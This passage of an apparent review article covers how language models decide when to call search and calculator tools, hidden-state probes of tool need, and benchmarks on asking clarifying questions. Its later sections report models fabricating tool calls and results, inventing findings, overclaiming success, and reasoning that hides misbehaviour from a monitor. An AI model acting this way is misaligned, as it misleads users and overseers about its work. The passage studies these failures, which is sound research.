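On those factual questions, forced search raised the six open models' scores by 0.25 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. Some of that drop may come from an outdated answer key. The key still lists Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a job he left at the end of 2025, so a model that finds his successor is marked wrong.

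### How much of the hindsight score is real

GPT-5.5 scored about 0.85 with or without search, yet hindsight lifts it to 0.94. That looks like a large reward for better decisions, but much of it could be luck. For any two scores,

$$\max(s_0, s_1) = \frac{s_0 + s_1}{2} + \frac{|s_0 - s_1|}{2}$$

so hindsight rewards every difference between the two runs, whatever caused it. GPT-5.5's two scores must have differed by about 0.17 on a typical question. Forced search added 0.09 per question where it helped and took away 0.08 where it hurt, averaged over the whole set.

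This near-balance could reflect real benefits and real harms, but it could also appear if the search tool had no effect. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at a temperature of 1, so its answers vary from run to run. If its two scores on each question were independent draws from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 (one or two claims in a ten-claim answer), taking the higher score would add 0.085 on average, enough to explain the whole rise to 0.94.

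No real policy can achieve this kind of gain, because it must choose whether to call the tool before either answer is available. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with search and a 50% chance without it. Even a choice based on the exact chances would succeed only 50% of the time, while choosing the better answer after two independent runs would succeed 75% of the time. In general, if the chances are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the best advance choice succeeds with probability $\max(p_0, p_1)$ and the best choice in hindsight with probability $1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - p_1)$.

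The same problem arises in choosing which of several models should answer a question, and researchers have measured it there. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, estimated this excess from 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models. It was 0.4 percentage points on school maths, 3.5 on competition maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, found that picking the model with the best average over ten or fewer runs inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. With a single run per option, the result also depends heavily on which run is kept. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), this alone made the hindsight score for one pair of models range from 95.2% to 98.0%.

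A fairer way to make the estimate would be to run each condition several times, use some runs to decide whether to search, and score that decision on the others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applies this check to a different decision, how many answers to sample before taking a majority vote. The hindsight score falls by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for the other.

Even the part of the gap that isn't luck may be hard to close. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested methods for choosing among eight small models by looking only at the question. Picking the best model for each question in hindsight beat the best single model by 10 to 31 points, depending on the test, and the best method recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. Whether to search may be easier to predict than which model to use, but this result is a reason not to treat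 0.94 as a target.

Wu and colleagues do describe their hindsight policy as an upper bound that no real system could follow. Its gain is more believable for GPT-OSS-120B. Search added 0.20 where it helped and took away only 0.05 where it hurt, a difference that chance would not produce. The researchers also ran the open models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the variation in a model's own answers, though search results and GPT-4o's checks can still vary. But searching every time already gains 0.15 of the possible 0.20, so perfect decisions could add at most another 0.05.

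### When a calculator helps

A calculator always returns the right result for the expression it receives, so any harm must come from how the model uses it. Wu and colleagues tested three tasks: 1,319 word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard), 1,000 chains of multiplications, and the 1,000 squares. The table shows the share of correct answers without the calculator and when the model was forced to use it.

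| Model | Word problems | Multiplication chains | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.11 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

With a calculator, the stronger models became almost perfect at pure multiplication. On word problems, the calculator made six of the seven models worse, because they also had to work out what to calculate. Llama corrected 10 wrong answers but changed 219 right answers to wrong ones.

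The format of tool calls may explain some of these losses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the effect of the tool's result from that of the extra instructions and the calling procedure. They found that the procedure itself can lower performance, which they call a "tool-use tax". Forced-tool scores include this effect, so they can fall even when the tool returns something helpful. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, which biases the results toward the calculator. The limit leaves little room for long multiplication, so some models might need the calculator less if they could write more.

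When models could choose whether to use the calculator, most called it far more often than it helped. On the word problems, Gemma called it 94% of the time, but the calculator corrected a wrong answer in only 8% of cases. Mistral had the opposite problem on the squares, where it didn't call the calculator in 305 of the 656 cases in which doing so would have corrected its answer.

### Spending a limited budget

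The price of a search is usually small. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual rate for the text they bring back. Ignoring the text, a search costs one cent. If a fully correct answer is worth $v$ dollars more to the user than a completely wrong one, searching pays when

$$v \times \Delta > 0.01$$

GPT-OSS-120B's average benefit from searching is 0.15, so searching every time is worthwhile if $v$ is more than about 7 cents. GPT-5.5's average benefit is 0.01, so $v$ would have to be more than a dollar. Including waiting time would raise both minimum values of $v$.

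Repeated searches on the same question also have diminishing returns. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first search raises accuracy sharply, but the gains level off at around seven searches, and extra searches make models worse at recognising questions that have no answer.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models would adapt to a price by giving them an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and varying the cost of a call. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct often overspent even when a call cost more than $50 and the budget covered fewer than 200 calls. No model controlled its spending when the prompt gave the price and the number of calls made so far but not the number remaining.

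The models also used their calls on the wrong questions, but the comparison with the ideal plan is unfair. The ideal plan consists of the best $K$ of all 500 questions, chosen after the results are known. The model gets the questions one at a time, and only its first $K$ calls count. Even with perfect estimates of each question's value, a model would sometimes use up its $K$ calls before the most valuable questions arrived.

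### Stated need and actual calls

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without describing any particular tool. They tried three wordings, including "Do you need help to answer the question?" and "Do you know the answer to the question?" Small changes in wording noticeably shifted the answers, so a model's stated need for help depends partly on how the question is phrased.

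Models that reported needing help were generally more likely to call the tool, but there were many exceptions. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help with arithmetic, yet it often used the calculator on multiplication problems that it had reported it could do alone. Cheng and colleagues also found that models' tool calls often don't match their need for tools.

Models also don't reliably make calls on the questions where they help. In a version of the entity test with a different search engine, search moved GPT-OSS-120B's answer up a band on 173 questions, but the model searched on only 79 of them. It made another 65 searches without that improvement. By this standard, its precision was 55% and its recall 46%.

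### Predicting need and benefit from hidden states

A model's internal activations may contain information about what it knows that its stated answers leave out. To use this information, Wu and colleagues left the open models unchanged and trained small neural networks on each model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer after it has read the question. One network predicts whether a tool call is needed, another predicts whether it will help, and a third makes the same prediction as the second but also takes the tool's description as input.

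The researchers trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest, rotating until they had covered every question. They report AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages of their figures for the six open models on the three search tasks:

| Task | Need | Benefit | Benefit, with tool description |
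|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Real user questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Need is easier to predict than benefit in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, though the difference is often small. The researchers think this is because a short description gives too little information about what a search will return. Noise may also contribute. Benefit compares two uncertain scores while need uses only one, so a network trained to predict benefit learns from labels with more errors.

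Better predictions did not always lead to better answers. On the entity task, the need estimator raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, but it also raised the share of questions searched from 30% to 72%. Searching every time also gives 0.76, so the estimator matched that score while saving more than a quarter of the searches. When searches were limited to 20% of questions, the estimator did slightly worse than the model's own choices, scoring 0.66 against 0.68. The other five models gained 0.01 to 0.03 under that limit, partly because the estimator could rank all the questions before searching for any of them.

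For Mistral, the estimator raised the score from 0.70 to 0.79 by having it search on 73% of the questions. The improvement came from making Mistral search at all, since searching on a random 73% would have done about as well. The estimator's AUROC for this model is 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On real user questions, forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search lowered its average score from 0.53 to 0.45. When the model decided whether to search, it searched on 38% of the questions and scored 0.57. When the need estimator decided, the model searched on 68% and scored 0.50. Even if the model cannot answer a question well alone, it should not search if searching makes the answer worse.

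Predicting whether a call will help may be more practical when there are few tools and many records of past calls. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of an agent's work so far, including the call it was about to make, and skipped calls that seemed unlikely to correct the answer. This cut token use to 64–69% of the original with little change in average accuracy, even when the training records came from other benchmarks.

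## Skipped and unnecessary tool calls

A prompt that urges a model to use its tools more may fix underuse but worsen overuse, so a developer needs to know which error the model tends to make. Cheng and colleagues found that a model's usual error can depend on the task. They tested four small open models on factual questions as well as arithmetic, again counting a tool as needed if the model failed even once in ten tries without it. They then gave each model a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the questions, and recorded whether it called the tool.

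The 4,000 arithmetic problems range from sums like 21 + 59 to products like 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 numbers. The 817 questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all items in the task. The last column gives the mismatch a model would have had if it had never called a tool, which equals the share of items where it needed one.

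| Task | Model | Skipped a needed call | Made an unneeded call | Total mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
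| | Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

Qwen3-8B heavily overused the calculator but underused search. Qwen3-4B had slightly more skipped calls than unnecessary ones in arithmetic, and slightly fewer on TruthfulQA. Both Llama models skipped more calls than they made unnecessarily on both tasks, though for Llama 3.1 8B the difference on TruthfulQA was only eight questions.

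These shares partly reflect how many chances each model had to make each error. Qwen3-8B solved about 86% of the arithmetic problems on every attempt, so it could not have skipped many needed calls. It called the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't, so need did affect its calls. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't, which is slightly worse than calling at random.

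In seven of the eight rows, the model's tool use would have matched its needs better if it had never called a tool. This looks bad for the models, but it also shows a weakness in the mismatch rate, which counts needless and skipped calls the same. A needless calculation takes a moment, while a skipped one may leave the user with a wrong answer. Nobody would want Llama 3.2 3B to stop using its calculator just to lower its mismatch rate by two points.

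### How much the one-failure rule matters

Failing once in ten tries is a strict test of need. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the rule marks the tool as needed with probability

$$1 - p^{10}$$

A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. The chance is 23% for five tries and 54% for fifteen.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement with five and fifteen tries instead of ten. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator was 26.2% with five tries, 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. The corresponding shares on TruthfulQA were 22.5%, 28.2% and 31.4%. Changing the temperature had a smaller effect. All of these versions counted a problem as needing a tool after a single failure, so they don't show how the shares would change if one or two failures were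 allowed.

A looser rule moves items from "needed" to "not needed". Some skipped calls then stop counting as errors, but some justified calls start counting as unnecessary, so the effect on the total depends on the model. Under the five-try rule, 6.7% of the arithmetic problems would move for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.2% for Qwen3-8B. If the models called the calculator on those problems as often as on the others that needed it, the mismatch would fall by about three points for Llama and rise by about two for Qwen3-8B.

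The strict rule cannot explain Qwen3-8B's overuse of tools. The model solved each of the 1,526 problems behind that 38.2% in all ten attempts, so no looser rule would make those calls necessary.

This objection applies more to the Llama models' skipped calls, but those models probably fail most of the problems involved more than occasionally. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of problems with at least one failure in five tries is 87% of the share with at least one in fifteen. That figure would be about 52% if the model failed each of these problems only one time in ten. The actual figure for Qwen3-4B is 57%, so the rule probably overstates that model's need for a calculator by quite a lot.

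A skipped call also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model that fails one try in ten will usually be right on the scored run, but the mismatch rate still counts the skipped call as an error. The rule doesn't check whether the tool would have helped, which matters more for search than for a calculator.

### Reading need and action from hidden states

Why would a model skip a calculator it needs? It might have no information about its own limits, or it might have the information and fail to use it. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' hidden states. The first probe predicts whether the model needs the tool:

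$$\hat{n}(x) = \sigma\left(w_c^\top h(x) + b_c\right)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for item $x$, and $w_c$ is a list of weights of the same length. The function $\sigma$ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts that the tool is needed if this number is above 0.5. The weights $w_c$ also define a direction in the space of hidden states, from "not needed" to "needed". A second probe, with weights $w_a$, predicts whether the model will call the tool.

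The team trained both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, then tested them on the held-out 30% of items. Because the groups differed in size, they scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. They treat scores of 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good.

On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers for most models. On TruthfulQA, it reached that level in far fewer places, mainly near the end of the question in the Llama models. The researchers' explanation is that arithmetic gets visibly harder as the expression grows, while a hard factual question may look just like an easy one. The probe for whether the model would call a tool scored at least 0.4 over broad regions of nearly every model on both tasks.

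The models seem to use the signal that the call probe detects. Pushing the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B against the call direction stopped at least 94.5% of the unneeded calls in every test. Pushing them the other way got the models to make at least 98% of the calls they had skipped in three of the four tests, and 66% in the fourth, which tested Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA.

Next they measured the angle between the two directions by its cosine:

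$$\cos(w_c, w_a) = \frac{w_c^\top w_a}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_a \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. On arithmetic, the directions partly lined up at some earlier positions in the two Qwen models. But in all four models, they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the question, from which the model produces its first word or tool call. When the directions are at right angles, a stronger "needed" signal along $w_c$ does not raise the score for making a call.

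The team found the same pattern in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. At the last layer and last token, the cosine was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, although both need and action were readable elsewhere in the model.

The angle is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. Nearly right angles are therefore expected even between probes that learned nothing. They are also unsurprising when a model's tool calls have little to do with whether it needs the tool, as with Llama 3.2 3B. The loss of alignment in the Qwen models is more informative, because it shows that the probes could detect shared structure where it existed.

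A more direct test would push the hidden states along the need direction in the middle layers and check whether calls increase. Cheng and colleagues intervened only along the call direction. They argue that no visible output would faithfully show what a model internally recognises, and they describe the need result as a correlation.

### From recognition to action

To locate the errors, the researchers checked three things for each item: whether the model needed the tool, what the need probe predicted at the last layer and last token, and whether the model made the call. If the probe was right but the model skipped a needed call or made an unnecessary one, they counted the error as a failure to act on what the model had recognised, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". This was by far the largest group of errors for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on both tasks.

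Many of these errors occurred when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they were not just borderline decisions.

The researchers then used the probe to control tool calls on held-out items. They forced the model to begin a call when the probe predicted that one was needed, and blocked calls otherwise.

| Model | Task | Mismatch before | Mismatch with the probe deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
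| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

These figures allow a rough check on the tracing. With the probe in control, the remaining mismatch is the probe's own error rate. Qwen3-8B's calls mismatched its needs on 41.6% of arithmetic problems, and the probe was wrong on only 9.4%, so it must have been right on at least 32 of those 41.6 points. The corresponding minimum for Llama 3.1 8B is 23 of 37.8 points. On TruthfulQA the minimums are only 11 of 30.5 and 13 of 28.7, so there the conclusion depends more on the item-by-item tracing. (This assumes that the tracing and the intervention used equally accurate probes.)

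Blocking every call would have achieved most of the probe's improvement on Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch, cutting it to roughly 14.5%, compared with 9.4% with the probe. The probe's result is much more impressive for Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut arithmetic mismatch to 14.8%, while blocking every call would have left it at about 41%.

I would be careful with the word "knowing".

The researchers trained the probe on thousands of examples of each model's successes and failures, but the model itself had no such training. A classifier can learn that three-digit multiplication often goes wrong even if the model represents nothing about its own ability. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only each expression's length and operators would help. If that classifier did just as well, the hidden states would contain a description of the problem, and the model would never have learned to connect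 hard problems with the calculator.

The models could not reliably report what the probe could detect. Before the models solved each item, Cheng and colleagues also asked them whether a tool was necessary, "yes" or "no". On arithmetic, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23). On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every question.

Asking about need first also changed between 18% and 49% of call decisions compared with ordinary prompts, depending on the model and task. Most models then acted in line with their answer, probably because it was part of the conversation, although Qwen3-4B acted against its answer on 36% of TruthfulQA questions. A test that asks about need first may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when a user just gives it a task.

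### Skipped calls when the need is obvious

Many of the arithmetic problems were close to the limit of what a small model can do. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests cases where the right choice should be much clearer. Its 1,000 tasks are split evenly among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 need a tool to find a specific value, such as a company's current price-to-earnings ratio. The other 250 are control tasks that need no tool, such as explaining how dollar-cost averaging works.

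The simulated tools return values that differ from what a model is likely to remember. If a real share price was around $180 when the model was trained, for example, the tool might return $247.83. An answer of $180 then shows that the model ignored the result. Under the finance prompt's explicit instructions, the model must call a tool for specific values, treat the result as true and answer conceptual questions directly.

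A script and two language-model judges labelled each response by majority vote. The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four numeric columns cover the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last two cover the control tasks.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented content after the call | Made an unneeded call | Correct with no call |
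|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
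| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Every model except the two Llama models made unneeded calls on fewer than 2% of the control tasks. These models skipped 12% to 29% of the needed calls, and the skips accounted for at least two thirds of each model's failures on tasks that need a tool. Once they had a result, they usually reported it faithfully.

Some of the skips were probably failed attempts to call a tool. The judges' instructions count as skips both refusals and calls that the model wrote as plain text and the software never ran. One judge's instructions also count calls to the wrong tool. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B has a skip rate of 21% even though it called tools on nearly every control task.

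Qwen2.5-72B scored 89 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 70B on the control tasks, although the two models are almost the same size. About 78 points of that gap come from Llama's unneeded tool calls. The other 11 come from its direct answers, more than half of which were wrong. Soni concludes that model family and training matter more here than size. Llama 70B was much better than Llama 8B at using tool results, but it still called tools on most tasks that didn't need them.

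The low rates of unneeded calls in the other models are consistent with Qwen3-8B's heavy use of a calculator. The prompt states which type of question needs a tool, and the types are easy to tell apart, as with "What is the price of this share?" and "How does this work?" A model can follow that rule without knowing anything about its own abilities, but it needs that knowledge to decide whether it can multiply 504 by 61.

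How often models ignored tool results also varied by field. Among the 17 models other than Llama, the median model did so on 12.2% of finance tasks and 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, by the script's count. Models may sometimes use remembered share prices instead of the tool's value. The finance figure may also be too high, because the script can mark a faithful paraphrase as a failure.

### Claiming a tool call that never ran

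A skipped call is worse when the model claims to have made it, because the user then has a reason to trust a number that no tool returned. Soni left two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main comparison because they made no valid calls on tasks that needed a tool. In several cases they still wrote "Per", followed by a tool's name and a plausible value. The finance prompt's example answer begins the same way, so the models may have copied the expected format without doing the lookup. A problem in reading mistral-7b's output may also have prevented real calls from running.

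The software around a model can also cause this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models in a setup where they wrote their planned actions as plain text instead of making standard tool calls. In failed runs, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B.

The study examined 469 failed runs in which proprietary models received no tool result. In 462 of them, the model wrote the action and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer gave the result the model predicted. Stopping the model's output after the action would have prevented this. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B a standard tool-calling interface instead, the share of runs with a call rose from 61% to 93.5%. The fabrication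 rates therefore describe these models in this setup, and most of the models named are well behind current ones.

Ordinary users have run into the same behaviour. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code, or claimed to have visited a link or set a reminder. Some users objected, while others carried on without comment. The study also found many cases where the model answered questions about small sums or short pieces of code without explaining how it got the answers. These answers make no false claim about tool use, and many are probably correct, but a user can't tell from them whether any code ran.

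Newer models can still present unchecked claims as established facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but misdescribed what a project script did and built an analysis on an experimental design it hadn't verified. After the user checked the documents and challenged it, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The model had presented its accurate and invented findings with the same confidence, so the user had no easy way to tell them apart. This is a single case, and the model invented findings rather than explicitly claiming to have run a tool.

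An unneeded tool call can also mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive. Counting tool calls would not reveal this behaviour, because the model does use a tool.

The best recent evidence on false reports comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). One test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports from a model about its work, such as claiming actions it didn't complete, tools it couldn't access or checks it never ran. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A second test uses tasks that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. On slightly updated versions of both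 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly 8 and 16 times those of the newer GPT-6 Sol.

These are large improvements within one company's models, but they don't show how often users encounter false reports. OpenAI chose difficult coding tasks for the first test, and ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage deception.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, which gives a better idea of everyday use. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, down from 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's typical examples are overstated confidence and overclaimed success, but the flags cover many other kinds of misbehaviour. False claims of tool use should therefore occur in well under 13.6% of these tasks, provided the monitor catches most of them. It may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour because it relies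 partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models.

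## Noticing that information is missing and asking for it

Asking well for a missing detail takes four steps. Suppose a user tells the school assistant, which can now send email, "Send Tom Becker's report to his father." The family record lists two addresses for Mr Becker. The assistant first has to notice that the request doesn't specify which one to use. It should then check whether the record or an earlier message does (a note might mark one address as out of date, for example). If not, it should ask a specific question, such as "Should I use his home or his work address?", because "Can you give me more details?" leaves the user to work out what the problem is. Finally, it has to send the report to the address the user chooses.

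An agent can skip these steps and still succeed by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for a user while receiving images of what the user sees. Reviewers examined 78 runs in which the agent ended up with the right item. In 69, the agent chose it while at least two items still fitted the request, and only three of those choices followed a clarifying reply. Guessing can also fail. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), some agents never asked for a missing sorting rule and picked a different box from the one they chose when given the full task.

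### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory instructions

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, distinguish three kinds of gap. They planted 1,131 gaps in coding and database tasks, and these examples come from the database half:

- **A missing value** (476 gaps). A task asks for overcrowded schools, but nothing says how many pupils make a school overcrowded.
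- **An ambiguous request** (408). "The early days of the platform" could mean almost any period.
- **Contradictory instructions** (247). A query asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric, with no rule for reconciling the two.

When2Call's questions cover only missing information, and only in its most visible form, a required parameter with no value. An ambiguous phrase leaves no parameter empty, so the model can settle on one reading and every tool call will run without an error. The model may have to compare two passages in different files to find a contradiction.

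It isn't clear which kind of missing information causes the most failures. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three altered versions of each programming problem by removing the goal, removing a technical constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. In one experiment, GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems once it had the missing details. When it wrote code without asking for them, it solved 9.8% of the problems without a goal, 10.4% of those without a constraint and 6.7% of those with a vague term. Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest. But the percentages match 16, 17 and 11 problems out of 164, so that conclusion rests on a difference of five or six problems.

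*AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that clarification helps more when the goal is missing than when context, such as background facts, is missing. Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but with the estimated gains from clarification added, they succeeded 5 points more often. For missing context, adding the estimated gains only narrowed the corresponding deficit from 8.4 points to 5.3. No agent received clarification, so the figures that include it are estimates of what asking might recover.

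### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes real software, and half from BIRD, where it turns a question in plain language into a database query in SQL. The researchers chose tasks that leading models already did well on. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in each, by removing details, making them vague or adding a conflicting instruction.

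Most of the gaps surface only when the agent reads the code, explores the database or tries a solution. Recall of the gaps reached 61% when agents could explore, compared with 11% when they had to ask from the task text alone. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Each gap must have one exact answer that the agent can't guess or find for itself. Common defaults such as three retries don't qualify, because an experienced developer would guess them. The researchers discarded a finished task if agents that couldn't ask questions passed it at least 5% of the time, or if no model reached 85% with all the answers supplied. This rules out most of the lucky successes seen in EgoUseBench.

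The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad request for guidance gets no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets at most one. In a check against human labels, the tool recognised 91% of the valid questions and wrongly rejected the rest.

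The main score for asking, Ask-F1, is an F1 score in which precision $P$ and recall $R$ are

$$P = \frac{\text{questions that target a gap}}{\text{all questions asked}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{gaps the agent asked about}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

The harmonic mean stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each hit a different gap. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 8%, so

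$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.08}{0.80 + 0.08} = 14.5\%$$

### What the first models did

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Scores on the software tasks were lower still, and no model in the original comparison got above 9%. The table includes two models added later, and its last three columns cover both halves of the benchmark.

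| Model | Software tasks solved | Database tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 27% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 39% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 39% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 35% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2% | 5% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

Moderate recall leads to low success because a correct solution requires closing every gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If its chances of finding each gap were independent, it would find all four in a typical task 14% of the time ($0.61^4$), and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. It actually solved 39% of the tasks, so unasked questions could account for nearly all of its failures. The same estimate for GPT-5.4 is about 1%, far below its actual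 17%, so its successful questions must be concentrated in certain tasks.

The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed a gap. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per database task, although each had about four gaps. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Having the ask_human tool barely changed how these models failed.

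Claude more often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that in 45% of its "alignment" failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and still submitted an answer. That figure comes from nine of 20 database runs in which Claude had no way to ask for the missing information. The runs in which it had a tool for asking are better evidence, and the count was almost the same, at eight of 20.

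Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were about missing information. Asking still helped. Gemini's labelled tool-use failures on these tasks fell from 50 without ask_human to 17 with it. Cases where it never made the crucial call fell from 28 to three, and wrong calls fell from 19 to 14. The researchers stress that wrong calls rose from 38% to 82% of the failures.

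Reinforcement learning on such tasks raised a smaller model's Ask-F1 by 28 points on database work and 17 points on software work, which suggests that training can change these behaviors.

### Newer models and coding products

Scores have changed a good deal since the original results. On the live leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the top scores in early December 2026 were 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0% for Grok 4.7, all within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%. These appear to be the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the original results, and no explanation is given. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% instead of 24%, while GPT-5.4 has hardly changed. Comparing leaderboard scores only, the best is now about twice that of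 Opus 4.6.

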